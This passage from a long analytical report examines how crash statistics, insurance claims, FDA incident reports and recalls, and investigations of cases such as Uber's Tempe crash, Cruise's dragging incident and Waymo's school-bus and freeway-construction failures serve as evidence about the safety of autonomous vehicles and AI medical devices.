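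The choice of benchmark matters more. In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the human rate in the IIHS study is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of this gap, because without it Waymo's figure would still be about 4.6. Much of the rest probably comes from the area covered, since the IIHS benchmark includes quieter places. Waymo's benchmark fits its routes more closely but requires more modelling.

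Applying the IIHS human rates to Waymo's mileage up to June 2026 in the four cities gives about 373 expected injury crashes. Waymo had about 175, or 53 per cent fewer. This test is deliberately harsh on Waymo, whose count includes minor injuries that a human driver might never have reported. The result suggests that the choice of benchmark affects the size of Waymo's advantage but does not create it.

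Both benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* argues that beating these benchmarks is too low a standard, and Teoh and colleagues agree that crashing less often than people do does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo says it cannot calculate a rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. If such drivers had half the average injury rate, Waymo's 182 crashes would still be 64 per cent fewer than they would have over the same distance. The average driver is still the right comparison for predicting what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic.

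#### Blame and insurance claims

Waymo's count includes crashes that were entirely someone else's fault. The IIHS researchers judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor to only 10 of the 64 crashes. Counting only those 10 would be wrong, because the human figures also include blameless drivers. Ignoring fault also has the advantage of including crashes that a robotaxi helps to cause by behaving oddly, even if the other driver is legally responsible.

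Waymo's comparison counts a crash only if something touches the Waymo vehicle. If a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a cyclist, Waymo may have to report the crash but leaves it out of the comparison, because police data do not list vehicles that were not hit. The rule applies equally to Waymo and human drivers, but it could hide a hazard that is more common with driverless cars, which sometimes stop where a person would not.

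Insurance claims provide a measure that does not depend on police reports. Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, have studied liability claims together. According to Waymo, the first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76 per cent fewer property damage claims than with human drivers, and no injury claims. A second study, covering 25 million miles, found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims.

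The second study also compared the driverless cars with human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which have better safety equipment than older ones. The reductions were almost as large, at 86 and 90 per cent, so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference. Claims data also have biases, for example because people may hesitate to claim against a car whose cameras recorded the crash.

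#### Deaths, freeways and empty cars

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small. The IIHS data support that judgement. Human drivers were involved in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles on the roads studied, so about six would be expected over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo had three, its rate would be half the human rate, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer about 15 per cent of the time. Waymo has now driven nearly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths.

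The rate of crashes that cause serious injury or death is the nearest substitute for a death rate, and it is much lower for driverless fleets. It would be a poor guide to deaths if driverless cars had a rare failure that was nearly always fatal.

The results also do not apply to freeways, which account for 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the areas IIHS studied. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025 and says it has driven too few miles there for a comparison. California has since barred Waymo from freeways, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. Success in the city is weak evidence of safety on freeways, which have few pedestrians or junctions but leave much less time to react because of the high speeds.

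Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study, 31 were empty, so nobody inside them could be injured. This lowers the injury rate but does not explain the 68 per cent reduction in crashes of all severities or the similar reduction in airbag crashes. Exposing fewer people to injury is a benefit, unless the empty cars add to traffic.

Streetsblog cites a report that Waymos spend nearly 15 per cent more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. Even if this meant 15 per cent more miles for the same trips, injury crashes would fall by 79 per cent instead of 82. To cancel the benefit, a robotaxi with 82 per cent fewer crashes per mile would have to drive more than five miles for each human mile it replaced. Waymo argues that it would take an increase of more than 80 per cent in total traffic, which is not the right calculation. But trips that replace a train journey or a walk remove no human driving,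 so their crashes are all additional.

#### New software in old averages

The combined figures cover many versions of the software, so they can obscure the effect of a bad update. If an update had doubled the injury crash rate in the latest quarter, when the cars drove 50 million miles, the total rate would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.79 per million miles, and the reduction would still be 79 per cent. Quarterly rates would show the problem much sooner, because that quarter would have had about 67 injury crashes instead of the usual 34. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew.

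Crash rates omit some failures. Streetsblog lists driverless cars that blocked emergency vehicles, parked in bike lanes or passed school buses. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance by five minutes may contribute to a death without hitting anything, and mileage data do not show how often this happens.

### Fleets that do not publish their miles

The IIHS researchers found that driverless cars from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since closed, had 41 crashes that a person would or might have reported to the police. The cars' crash rate would have been twice the study's human average if they had driven 5 million miles, and half that average if they had driven 20 million. The crash reports alone cannot show which rate is closer to the truth.

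The same researchers counted ten such crashes for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, none of them in driverless operation. These crashes are weak evidence about its present service, because a supervisor may have prevented others. The fleet may soon grow much larger. In July 2026, NHTSA allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

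The Los Angeles Times reports that Tesla also claims its technology is safer than human drivers, and that NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Cybercab a day after its launch in Austin. To test Tesla's claim, outsiders would need to know how many miles its robotaxis drove with and without an attendant. Baidu's robotaxis operate mainly in China, where the American order does not apply. A fair comparison for them would require Chinese crash reports and a benchmark for human drivers on the same streets.

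Comparing crash descriptions cannot replace mileage data, because companies can ask NHTSA to keep the descriptions confidential, along with the software version and whether the car was within its operational design domain. Some published descriptions are completely blacked out. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their miles every month, broken down by place and by whether a person was supervising. NHTSA kept its crash-reporting order unchanged in May 2026 and described it as an early-warning system for finding defects.

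### Crash data on driver assistance

Level 2 systems are in millions of private cars, but their crash data are worse. The order requires manufacturers to report a Level 2 crash only if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a person outside a car. Many manufacturers learn of a crash only if the owner tells them, while others receive data from the car almost at once. NHTSA warns that a company with better data links may therefore report more crashes than others even if its cars are no less safe. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises the 2025 revision for doing little about underreporting by companies.

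Insurance data avoid part of this problem because researchers can compare similar cars with and without a system. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published studies of insurance claims and police reports for BMW and Nissan models. They found no convincing evidence that Level 2 systems prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by features such as automatic emergency braking.

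The systems may still have an effect. If drivers use one for a tenth of their miles and it prevents 30 per cent of crashes in those miles, total crashes fall by only about 3 per cent, which could easily go undetected in claims data. A small harm could go undetected for the same reason. Better evidence would need to include the number of miles driven with the system switched on and the type of road.

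Tesla has published the number of miles per crash with its Autopilot system on and compared it with the average for American drivers. Such comparisons can mislead because people use driver assistance mostly on freeways, where crashes are less frequent per mile. In a made-up example, drivers have 1 crash per million miles on freeways and 4 on other roads. If half of all miles are driven on freeways, the average is 2.5. A Level 2 system that has no effect on crash risk but is used on freeways for 90 per cent of its miles would have a rate of 1.3 and appear to prevent 48 per cent of crashes.

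Comparing crash rates on similar roads would correct that error, but the rate would still measure the driver and the system together. If the software steers towards a barrier once every 10,000 miles and the driver corrects it every time, the crash rate is zero. The same software could crash 100 times in a million miles without a driver. A good record under supervision therefore cannot show that a car is ready to drive alone unless the company also counts the driver's interventions and works out what would have happened without them.

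## Incident reports and recalls of medical devices

In the United States, makers of medical devices have to report failures to a public database, but not how often hospitals use their products. Researchers can use the reports to find kinds of failure that are too rare for a trial to detect, but they can't tell from them how common those failures are. Waymo, by contrast, publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rate.

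### How a report reaches the FDA

Manufacturers, importers and facilities that use devices, such as hospitals and nursing homes, must report certain events to the FDA. According to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries linked to its device, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. It usually has 30 days, or five if it must act quickly to prevent substantial harm to the public. Clinicians and patients may file reports voluntarily.

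The FDA's public database of these reports is called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Each report names the device and its maker, classifies the event as a malfunction, an injury or a death, and describes what happened, according to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*. In March 2026, the FDA launched a single system for all the products it regulates, which was due to replace MAUDE by the end of May and to publish reports in real time. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a note to companies from the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that the duty to report has not changed. The firm also expects more people to misread the data, because the new system makes it easy to compare products on a chart.

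Many failures go unreported. If software fails to flag a bleed on a brain scan and the radiologist misses it too, somebody has to discover the bleed later, suspect the software as well as the radiologist, and tell the hospital or the manufacturer. The manufacturer then has to decide whether the rules require a report. Doctors may also ignore a product they find useless, and Babic and colleagues note that nobody normally treats this as reportable.

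The reports that are filed lack much of the information an analyst would need. MAUDE does not record how often a device is used, so its report counts cannot show which product is riskier, as *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* warns. A report need not identify the software version or explain the AI's role. Of the reports on AI devices that Babic and colleagues examined, 32 per cent lack the date of the event, compared with 22 per cent for devices in general, and all lack the place.

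Even finding the relevant reports is difficult. MAUDE received 5.1 million reports from 2015 to 2019, but *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found only 215 under the product codes for stand-alone software. Many AI products are part of a larger machine and have other codes, so researchers have to search for them by name and then read the descriptions. Expert review is slow and expensive, so Wang, Lyell and colleagues have tested programs that sort the descriptions.

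### Broken machines and misunderstood results

Australian researchers read 266 reports on 25 machine-learning devices, filed between January 2015 and October 2021. They found that 43 (16 per cent) described harm to a patient and 175 (66 per cent) described a hazard that could have caused harm in other circumstances. Another 11 were near misses, in which someone noticed the problem in time. (The paper's abstract, which Sebin and Karaman Sebin follow, states that 9 per cent of events disrupted care, but the results section puts this at 3 per cent.)

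Most of these reports have little to do with machine learning. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of them, and typical faults were an arm that moved by itself or a scan that stopped halfway. In 23 of the 43 cases of harm, the patient received extra X-rays, usually because staff had to repeat a scan. The researchers attributed only 25 reports (9 per cent) mainly to errors in an algorithm. In one, software that estimates blood flow from heart scans found no significant problem in a patient who had just had a heart attack and then needed an emergency procedure to open an artery.

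The researchers also separated faults in the device from faults in its use:

| Main problem | Reports | Reports of harm | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | 248 | 33 | 13% |
| Use | 18 | 10 | 56% |

Five of the reports on use came from people who had a heart attack while a home heart monitor reported a normal rhythm. One delayed going to hospital because of the reading. The monitor could detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks. The manufacturer blamed the users because the label stated this limit. But a warning on a label is the weakest kind of remedy under ISO 14971, and someone with chest pain is unlikely to reread it.

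The table suggests that faults in use are about four times as likely to cause harm, but the reporting rules could account for much of that difference. A manufacturer must report a dangerous malfunction even if nobody was hurt. If a user makes a mistake and nobody is hurt, the manufacturer will probably never hear of it. The 18 reports therefore probably overrepresent harmful mistakes.

### Failures that no single report reveals

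Babic and colleagues examined a larger set of reports, 943 from 2010 to 2023, on devices that use AI. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose meter, accounted for 594 of them. These products may be more widely used than the others, or their makers may report more conscientiously, so the counts do not show that they are the most dangerous. A system for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

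The classification of events is unreliable too. Only two of the 943 reports are classified as deaths, and both descriptions indicate that the device was not involved. Babic and colleagues also object to an "injury" report about a heart scan wrongly read as negative, because the company traced the mistake to an analyst and not to its software. That objection is weaker, because the rules list user error among the possible causes of a reportable event, and a misread scan affects the patient the same way whether a person or a program misread it.

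Their most important criticism is that many failures of learned systems are not visible in any one patient. If software gives a patient an 80 per cent chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the software may still be working correctly, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients an 80 per cent chance each and only 30 have the disease, it is badly calibrated. But the 70 healthy patients may each have a different doctor, and no doctor would see a malfunction to report.

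Distribution shift causes the same difficulty. Researchers detected the decline in the US veterans' model's performance by comparing predictions with outcomes across the whole population. A product that works well on average but badly for one group of patients could also escape notice. Babic and colleagues do not consider these limitations a defect in MAUDE, which the FDA built for devices such as hip implants and stents, whose failure a doctor can often recognize from one patient.

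### Why counts of recalls differ

Recalls are a more reliable measure, because a company has to conclude that something is wrong before it starts one, but published counts differ. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker and colleagues) reports 43 recalled devices, and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same count. Three other papers report different counts: *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025), *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), and *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues,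 2025).

| Study | Devices examined | Devices recalled | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | – |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | – | 162 |

Some of the differences come from how the studies selected devices and counted events. Lin's list of devices stops in July 2023, more than a year before Ren's. Chen and colleagues included only products that came through the most common clearance route. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a single recall that covers three devices counts three times.

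The gap between 43 and 60 recalled devices is harder to explain. Lee's list has only 47 more devices than Ren's, and it is unlikely that 17 of those 47 had been recalled. Lee and colleagues searched in November 2024, three months after Ren's study period ended, which may account for a few more of the extra recalled devices. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in how the two teams matched recall notices to devices.

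None of these figures is a count of AI failures. Lin and colleagues list recalls for short battery life, a probe handle that could crack, and grease in a scanner that left dots on images of the head. One product accounted for 27 of their 113 recalls. According to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, nearly a quarter of the entries on the FDA's list are scanners and other imaging systems, which typically use AI for tasks such as reducing noise or positioning the patient. A recall of one of these machines may be unrelated to its AI.

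Chen and colleagues found that companies attributed 46 per cent of recalls of AI devices to software, compared with 9 per cent for other devices cleared by the same route. This is unsurprising because most AI devices consist only of software. Companies were still investigating the cause of another 23 per cent of the AI device recalls.

Recalls of AI devices also tend to come early. Lee and colleagues found that 43 per cent took place within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared by that route. Reuters described this as twice the recall rate, which is a different quantity. The comparison is also biased against AI devices, because many are new and a device on sale for only a year can only have had an early recall. Recalls are still somewhat concentrated early after allowing for the devices' ages, with 3.4 per cent of devices having a recall in their first year and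 about 1.5 per cent a year in the next two.

### Are untested devices recalled more often?

Companies had recalled 2.6 per cent of the devices with a clinical performance study in Ren's data, 7.8 per cent of those without one, and 7.2 per cent of those missing this information. This is weak evidence that a clinical study cuts the risk of recall by two-thirds, because the percentages are based on only 13, 17 and 13 recalled devices, and the groups differed in other ways. In particular, products that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent for software alone.

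Ren and colleagues used a Bayesian model to adjust for such differences. For a typical radiology product with hardware and no reported problems, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7 per cent with a clinical study (95 per cent credible interval 1.2 to 12.7 per cent) and 4.9 per cent without one (1.6 to 16.8 per cent). The adjustment removes most of the raw difference, and the intervals are too wide to show whether the rest is real.

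Lee and colleagues found a stronger association, with the odds of recall 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They adjusted for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for whether the product included hardware, which was the strongest predictor in Ren's model. Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices but had 92 per cent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press such companies to launch too soon. The difference could also arise because these companies make more of the large machines and have more customers to discover faults.

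Ren and colleagues also write that problems with use "most often triggered recalls", which goes beyond their data. They recorded whether anyone had ever reported such a problem with a device, not whether it was the reason for the recall. Chen and colleagues used the companies' stated reasons and attributed only 2 of 162 recalls to use error. Companies may be too quick to blame other causes, but a report of misuse and a later recall can also concern unrelated faults.

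Often no incident report precedes a recall. Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren's study, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE and no matching safety notice from any of 18 European countries. Some companies may have found the fault themselves, as they should with good monitoring. In other cases, the researchers may have missed a report that had the product under a slightly different name.

### TruDi: eight reports before AI and 100 after

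The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to the system in 2021, about three years after it went on the market. In February 2026, Reuters reported that the FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports about TruDi before the change, including one of an injury, and at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events since.

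According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly after the system gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. A surgeon punctured the base of one patient's skull, and cerebrospinal fluid leaked from another's nose. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both have sued in Texas, claiming that the AI contributed to their injuries, and one argues that the product was safer without it.

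Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi, AI and the alleged injuries. Both lawsuits were ongoing when Reuters published its investigation.

Reports about TruDi rose from eight in three years to 100 in about four years, or from fewer than three a year to 25. This roughly ninefold increase is too large to be chance, but the reports do not include the number of operations. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation did not change. If they used it only twice as often, the number per operation rose nearly fivefold.

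People may also have become more likely to report problems. Surgeons who know that a product has new software may blame it for a complication they would once have attributed to a difficult operation, and a lawsuit can prompt reports about earlier cases. Sinus surgeons work close to the brain and major arteries, so some injuries of this kind happen without a navigation system.

It is also uncertain whether TruDi's machine-learning component could have caused the reported errors. Acclarent has said this component identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. A navigation system also has to track the instruments and align the patient's head with an earlier scan. A mistake in either step could make the system show an instrument in the wrong place even if the AI worked perfectly.

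These gaps also mean that the reports cannot rule out a connection between the AI and the injuries. Integra says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, which is a fair description of what MAUDE contains. To find out whether there is a connection, researchers would need the number of injuries per operation before and after the change, preferably compared with a navigation system that had no AI in either period. To find out whether the AI contributed to a particular injury, they would need a record of what the screen displayed and which component had produced it.

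### Proposals for better reporting

The easiest improvement would be to record the software version, which a product could add to a report automatically. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 study of radiology AI devices in which 44.9 per cent had had their software version updated. The study also found links between adverse events, recalls and software defects. Without version numbers, nobody can tell whether ten reports concern one bad update or ten unrelated faults. Lee and colleagues add that a software update does not appear in recall data unless the company labels it a recall, so a dangerous fault can appear and be fixed without any public record.

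Chen and colleagues discuss unique device identifiers, codes that make it possible to track a product and recall it faster. An incident report on a learned system should also state the alert threshold and name the equipment that supplied the data, since both affect the results.

Dividing the number of reports by the number of uses would give a rate. For robotic surgery, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* gives 10,624 reports for about 1.75 million procedures from 2000 to 2013. Injuries and deaths were about twice as common per procedure in heart surgery and head and neck surgery as in gynaecology and urology. Surgeons use robots most in gynaecology and urology, so a count of reports alone could easily have put the specialties in the opposite order. AI software could count its own uses, so a company could publish the total for each version every month, much as Waymo publishes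 the miles its cars drive.

Such rates would still depend on what share of failures people report. Suppose two products each fail 20 times in 100,000 uses. If hospitals report a tenth of the first product's failures and half of the second's, the first will have 2 reports per 100,000 uses and the second 10, so the second will look five times as dangerous. Rates are therefore most useful for comparing versions of one product in the same hospitals, where reporting habits are likely to change less.

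Reports of near misses would show how often people catch the software's errors. In Kenya's clinics, clinical officers rejected 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations that reviewers found, and those 48 would not normally appear in a database of injuries and malfunctions. But busy staff are unlikely to report every error they catch, and the FDA already processes about 6 million reports a year on all types of product. A hospital would probably learn more by reviewing a random sample of cases, as the researchers in Kenya did, because a sample also includes errors that nobody noticed.

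To detect failures that appear only across many patients, Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months on changes to the training data, the conditions of use and performance. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* recommends borrowing from drug safety, where researchers continue to study a medicine in a larger and more varied population after approval. Both proposals would catch the kind of drift that affected the veterans' model, provided that hospitals tell the manufacturer what happened to the patients. If outcomes are slow to appear, the software may have changed several times before the manufacturer learns of them.

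Babic and colleagues also suggest labels showing which patients a product was trained and tested on. A hospital could use such a label to check whether its own patients are different, but not whether the product's performance has since declined.

They would also like an independent investigation of serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report. This would prevent many of the misclassifications they found, but an investigation can take months, and other hospitals would continue to use the product in the meantime. It would be safer to keep the 30-day deadline and correct the report when the investigators have finished.

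## Investigated driving failures

The reports on TruDi do not establish what went wrong in each operation, but investigators have reconstructed the sequence of events in some failures of automated cars from sensor logs, video and interviews. Two US agencies do most of this work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot order them. NHTSA looks for defects and can press for a recall.

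### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo with the company's experimental automated driving system, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if the system made a mistake. The NTSB's final report, from November 2019, gives the timing of events almost to the hundredth of a second. The car was travelling at about 44 mph.

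| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Steering can no longer avoid her; the software holds back its response for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and starts to slow the car |
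| 0.02 | The safety driver takes the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg when the car was more than 100 metres away, which was ample room to stop. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving steadily into the car's path. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

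Uber had added the one-second delay so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. The car covered nearly 20 metres during the delay. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from the start of that second, it would still have hit Herzberg, but at roughly 16 mph instead of 39. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

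The safety driver was the only remaining safeguard, but she was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road. It also criticised Uber, which had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn, seldom checked the recordings of its drivers, and had no safety division. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the company's safety culture and state and federal testing policies among the issues the agency examined.

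The safeguards did not fail independently. Uber weakened the automatic braking because it expected the driver to intervene, then did little to make sure she would. This is close to what James Reason calls a latent failure.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, which triggered a programmed response to pull over. The car dragged the woman underneath it for about 20 feet, reaching more than 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had lost track of her even though a side camera still showed her legs.

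Emergency braking partly worked, but the next safeguard, pulling out of traffic, caused further harm. Pulling out of traffic is normally a good way to reach a minimal risk condition, but after this crash it was safest for the car to stay where it was. The car moved off within seconds, too soon for remote staff to help.

Cruise employees met regulators the next day and played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate reported that poor internet connections may have kept some officials from seeing the end of the video, and that employees who knew about the dragging stayed silent. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with NHTSA and agreed to pay $500,000.

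The software error and Cruise's silence about it had different causes, but together they were more dangerous than either alone, because a regulator cannot restrict a car for a fault it doesn't know about. Crash statistics would not have exposed the fault either. When Cruise recalled its 950 cars in November, it estimated that a similar collision could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its fleet had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver.

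### Waymo and school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. The car had come from a side street. It passed the front of the bus near the children getting off, then drove down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after media reports. Waymo's cars were covering about 2 million miles a week, and the agency judged that similar incidents had probably occurred (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

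In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that it had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles, and that this had caused no known trouble around school buses. In August 2025 it released software that predicted other road users' movements in a new way. In some encounters, the new software calculated that the waiting car was blocking the bus, so the car drove on to get out of the way. Two features that were each reasonable had interacted badly, without any component breaking. Nancy Leveson's hazard analysis is designed to find this kind of accident.

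Waymo's monitoring detected the problem fairly quickly. In October its engineers noticed that cars were passing more school buses, and they found the fault. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. After tests that Waymo called successful, it updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

On 20 November 2025 the Austin school district, which had documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars, asked the company to keep them off the road while children were getting on and off buses. In one violation, according to Government Technology, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. On 24 November Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo to ask whether it would comply with the district's request, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall (*School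 Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

The district told CBS News that Waymo had refused to stop operating during those hours and had received its 20th citation by 1 December, after the fix (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*). Atlanta's schools knew of six cases. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but said its recent fixes were enough. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

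In the filing, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November. So at least eight of Austin's 20 citations must have had another cause, or one that Waymo had not identified.

#### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

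The first safeguard worked when the car detected that it might have to wait and requested help from a human assistant. The human safeguard then failed because the assistant gave the wrong answer, and no later safeguard checked the answer. The NTSB has not yet explained the mistake, and possible causes include the camera view, the wording of the question and carelessness.

This failure differed from the one in September, when the software drove on without human input. Even if the November fix worked perfectly, it might not have prevented this failure. NHTSA had seen the possibility nearly six weeks earlier, when it asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses. Another Waymo passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

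#### Did the fix work?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether a recall had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, according to Anews' *US safety regulator opens probe following reports of burn injuries* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency also wants to find out what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

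NHTSA's statement is weaker evidence against the fix than it sounds, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months and the period after the fix was much longer. If there were 12 incidents in those two months and 18 in the next six, for example, most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have halved. The actual rates can't be checked because the published filing hides the total, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

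Waymo's statement is fairly strong evidence of improvement, but it does not show that the problem is fully fixed. The 12 citations Waymo linked to the fault came within about seven weeks. At that rate, it would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November 2026. Zero is far too few to be luck, provided that police and school districts were still issuing citations in the same way. But a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited, because a citation requires a camera or a witness and someone who decides to act. NHTSA has asked whether the November 2025 fix was enough by itself, and improvement since March would mean that it was not.

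### Waymo on freeways

Waymo started carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. NHTSA had opened an earlier investigation in May 2024 because of incidents that included Waymo cars entering construction zones. The agency closed that investigation in July 2025, citing its data analysis and two recalls, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). One recall followed a collision with a utility pole, and the other dealt with gates, chains and similar barriers.

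In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' response to planned closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

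One passenger told CBS News that his Waymo robotaxi sped up among construction signs and flashing lights in May, with police in pursuit (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The car eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential street.

On 19 May Waymo restricted freeway driving again and withdrew freeway service in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami (SFist, 2026). On 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. Waymo was still developing the remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information on planned closures and let remote staff do more if a car entered one. It began installing the update on 16 June, started to return to freeways on 25 June and finished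 installing by 29 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, however, dates the return to July.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market but continued tests with trained staff at the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The ban was still in force in mid-November, and the state will lift it only after Waymo shows that its corrections work.

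The signs and cones in these incidents were physical safeguards, but they failed because the cars' software misread them or gave them too little weight. The passenger could not take over, and nobody stopped the cars remotely in time. The cars could apparently still avoid people and objects, since Waymo reported no injury or collision on Route 101. Waymo's monitoring also worked in May, when the company restricted freeway driving the day after the incidents.

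Seven cars made the same mistake on one day, and their failures were not independent because the cars ran the same software. Whatever confused one could confuse the next. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, but one driver's mistake is weak evidence about the next driver. In a fleet, a single flaw can cause failures in thousands of cars, and a stretch of roadworks can expose it many times in a night.

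#### Flooded roads

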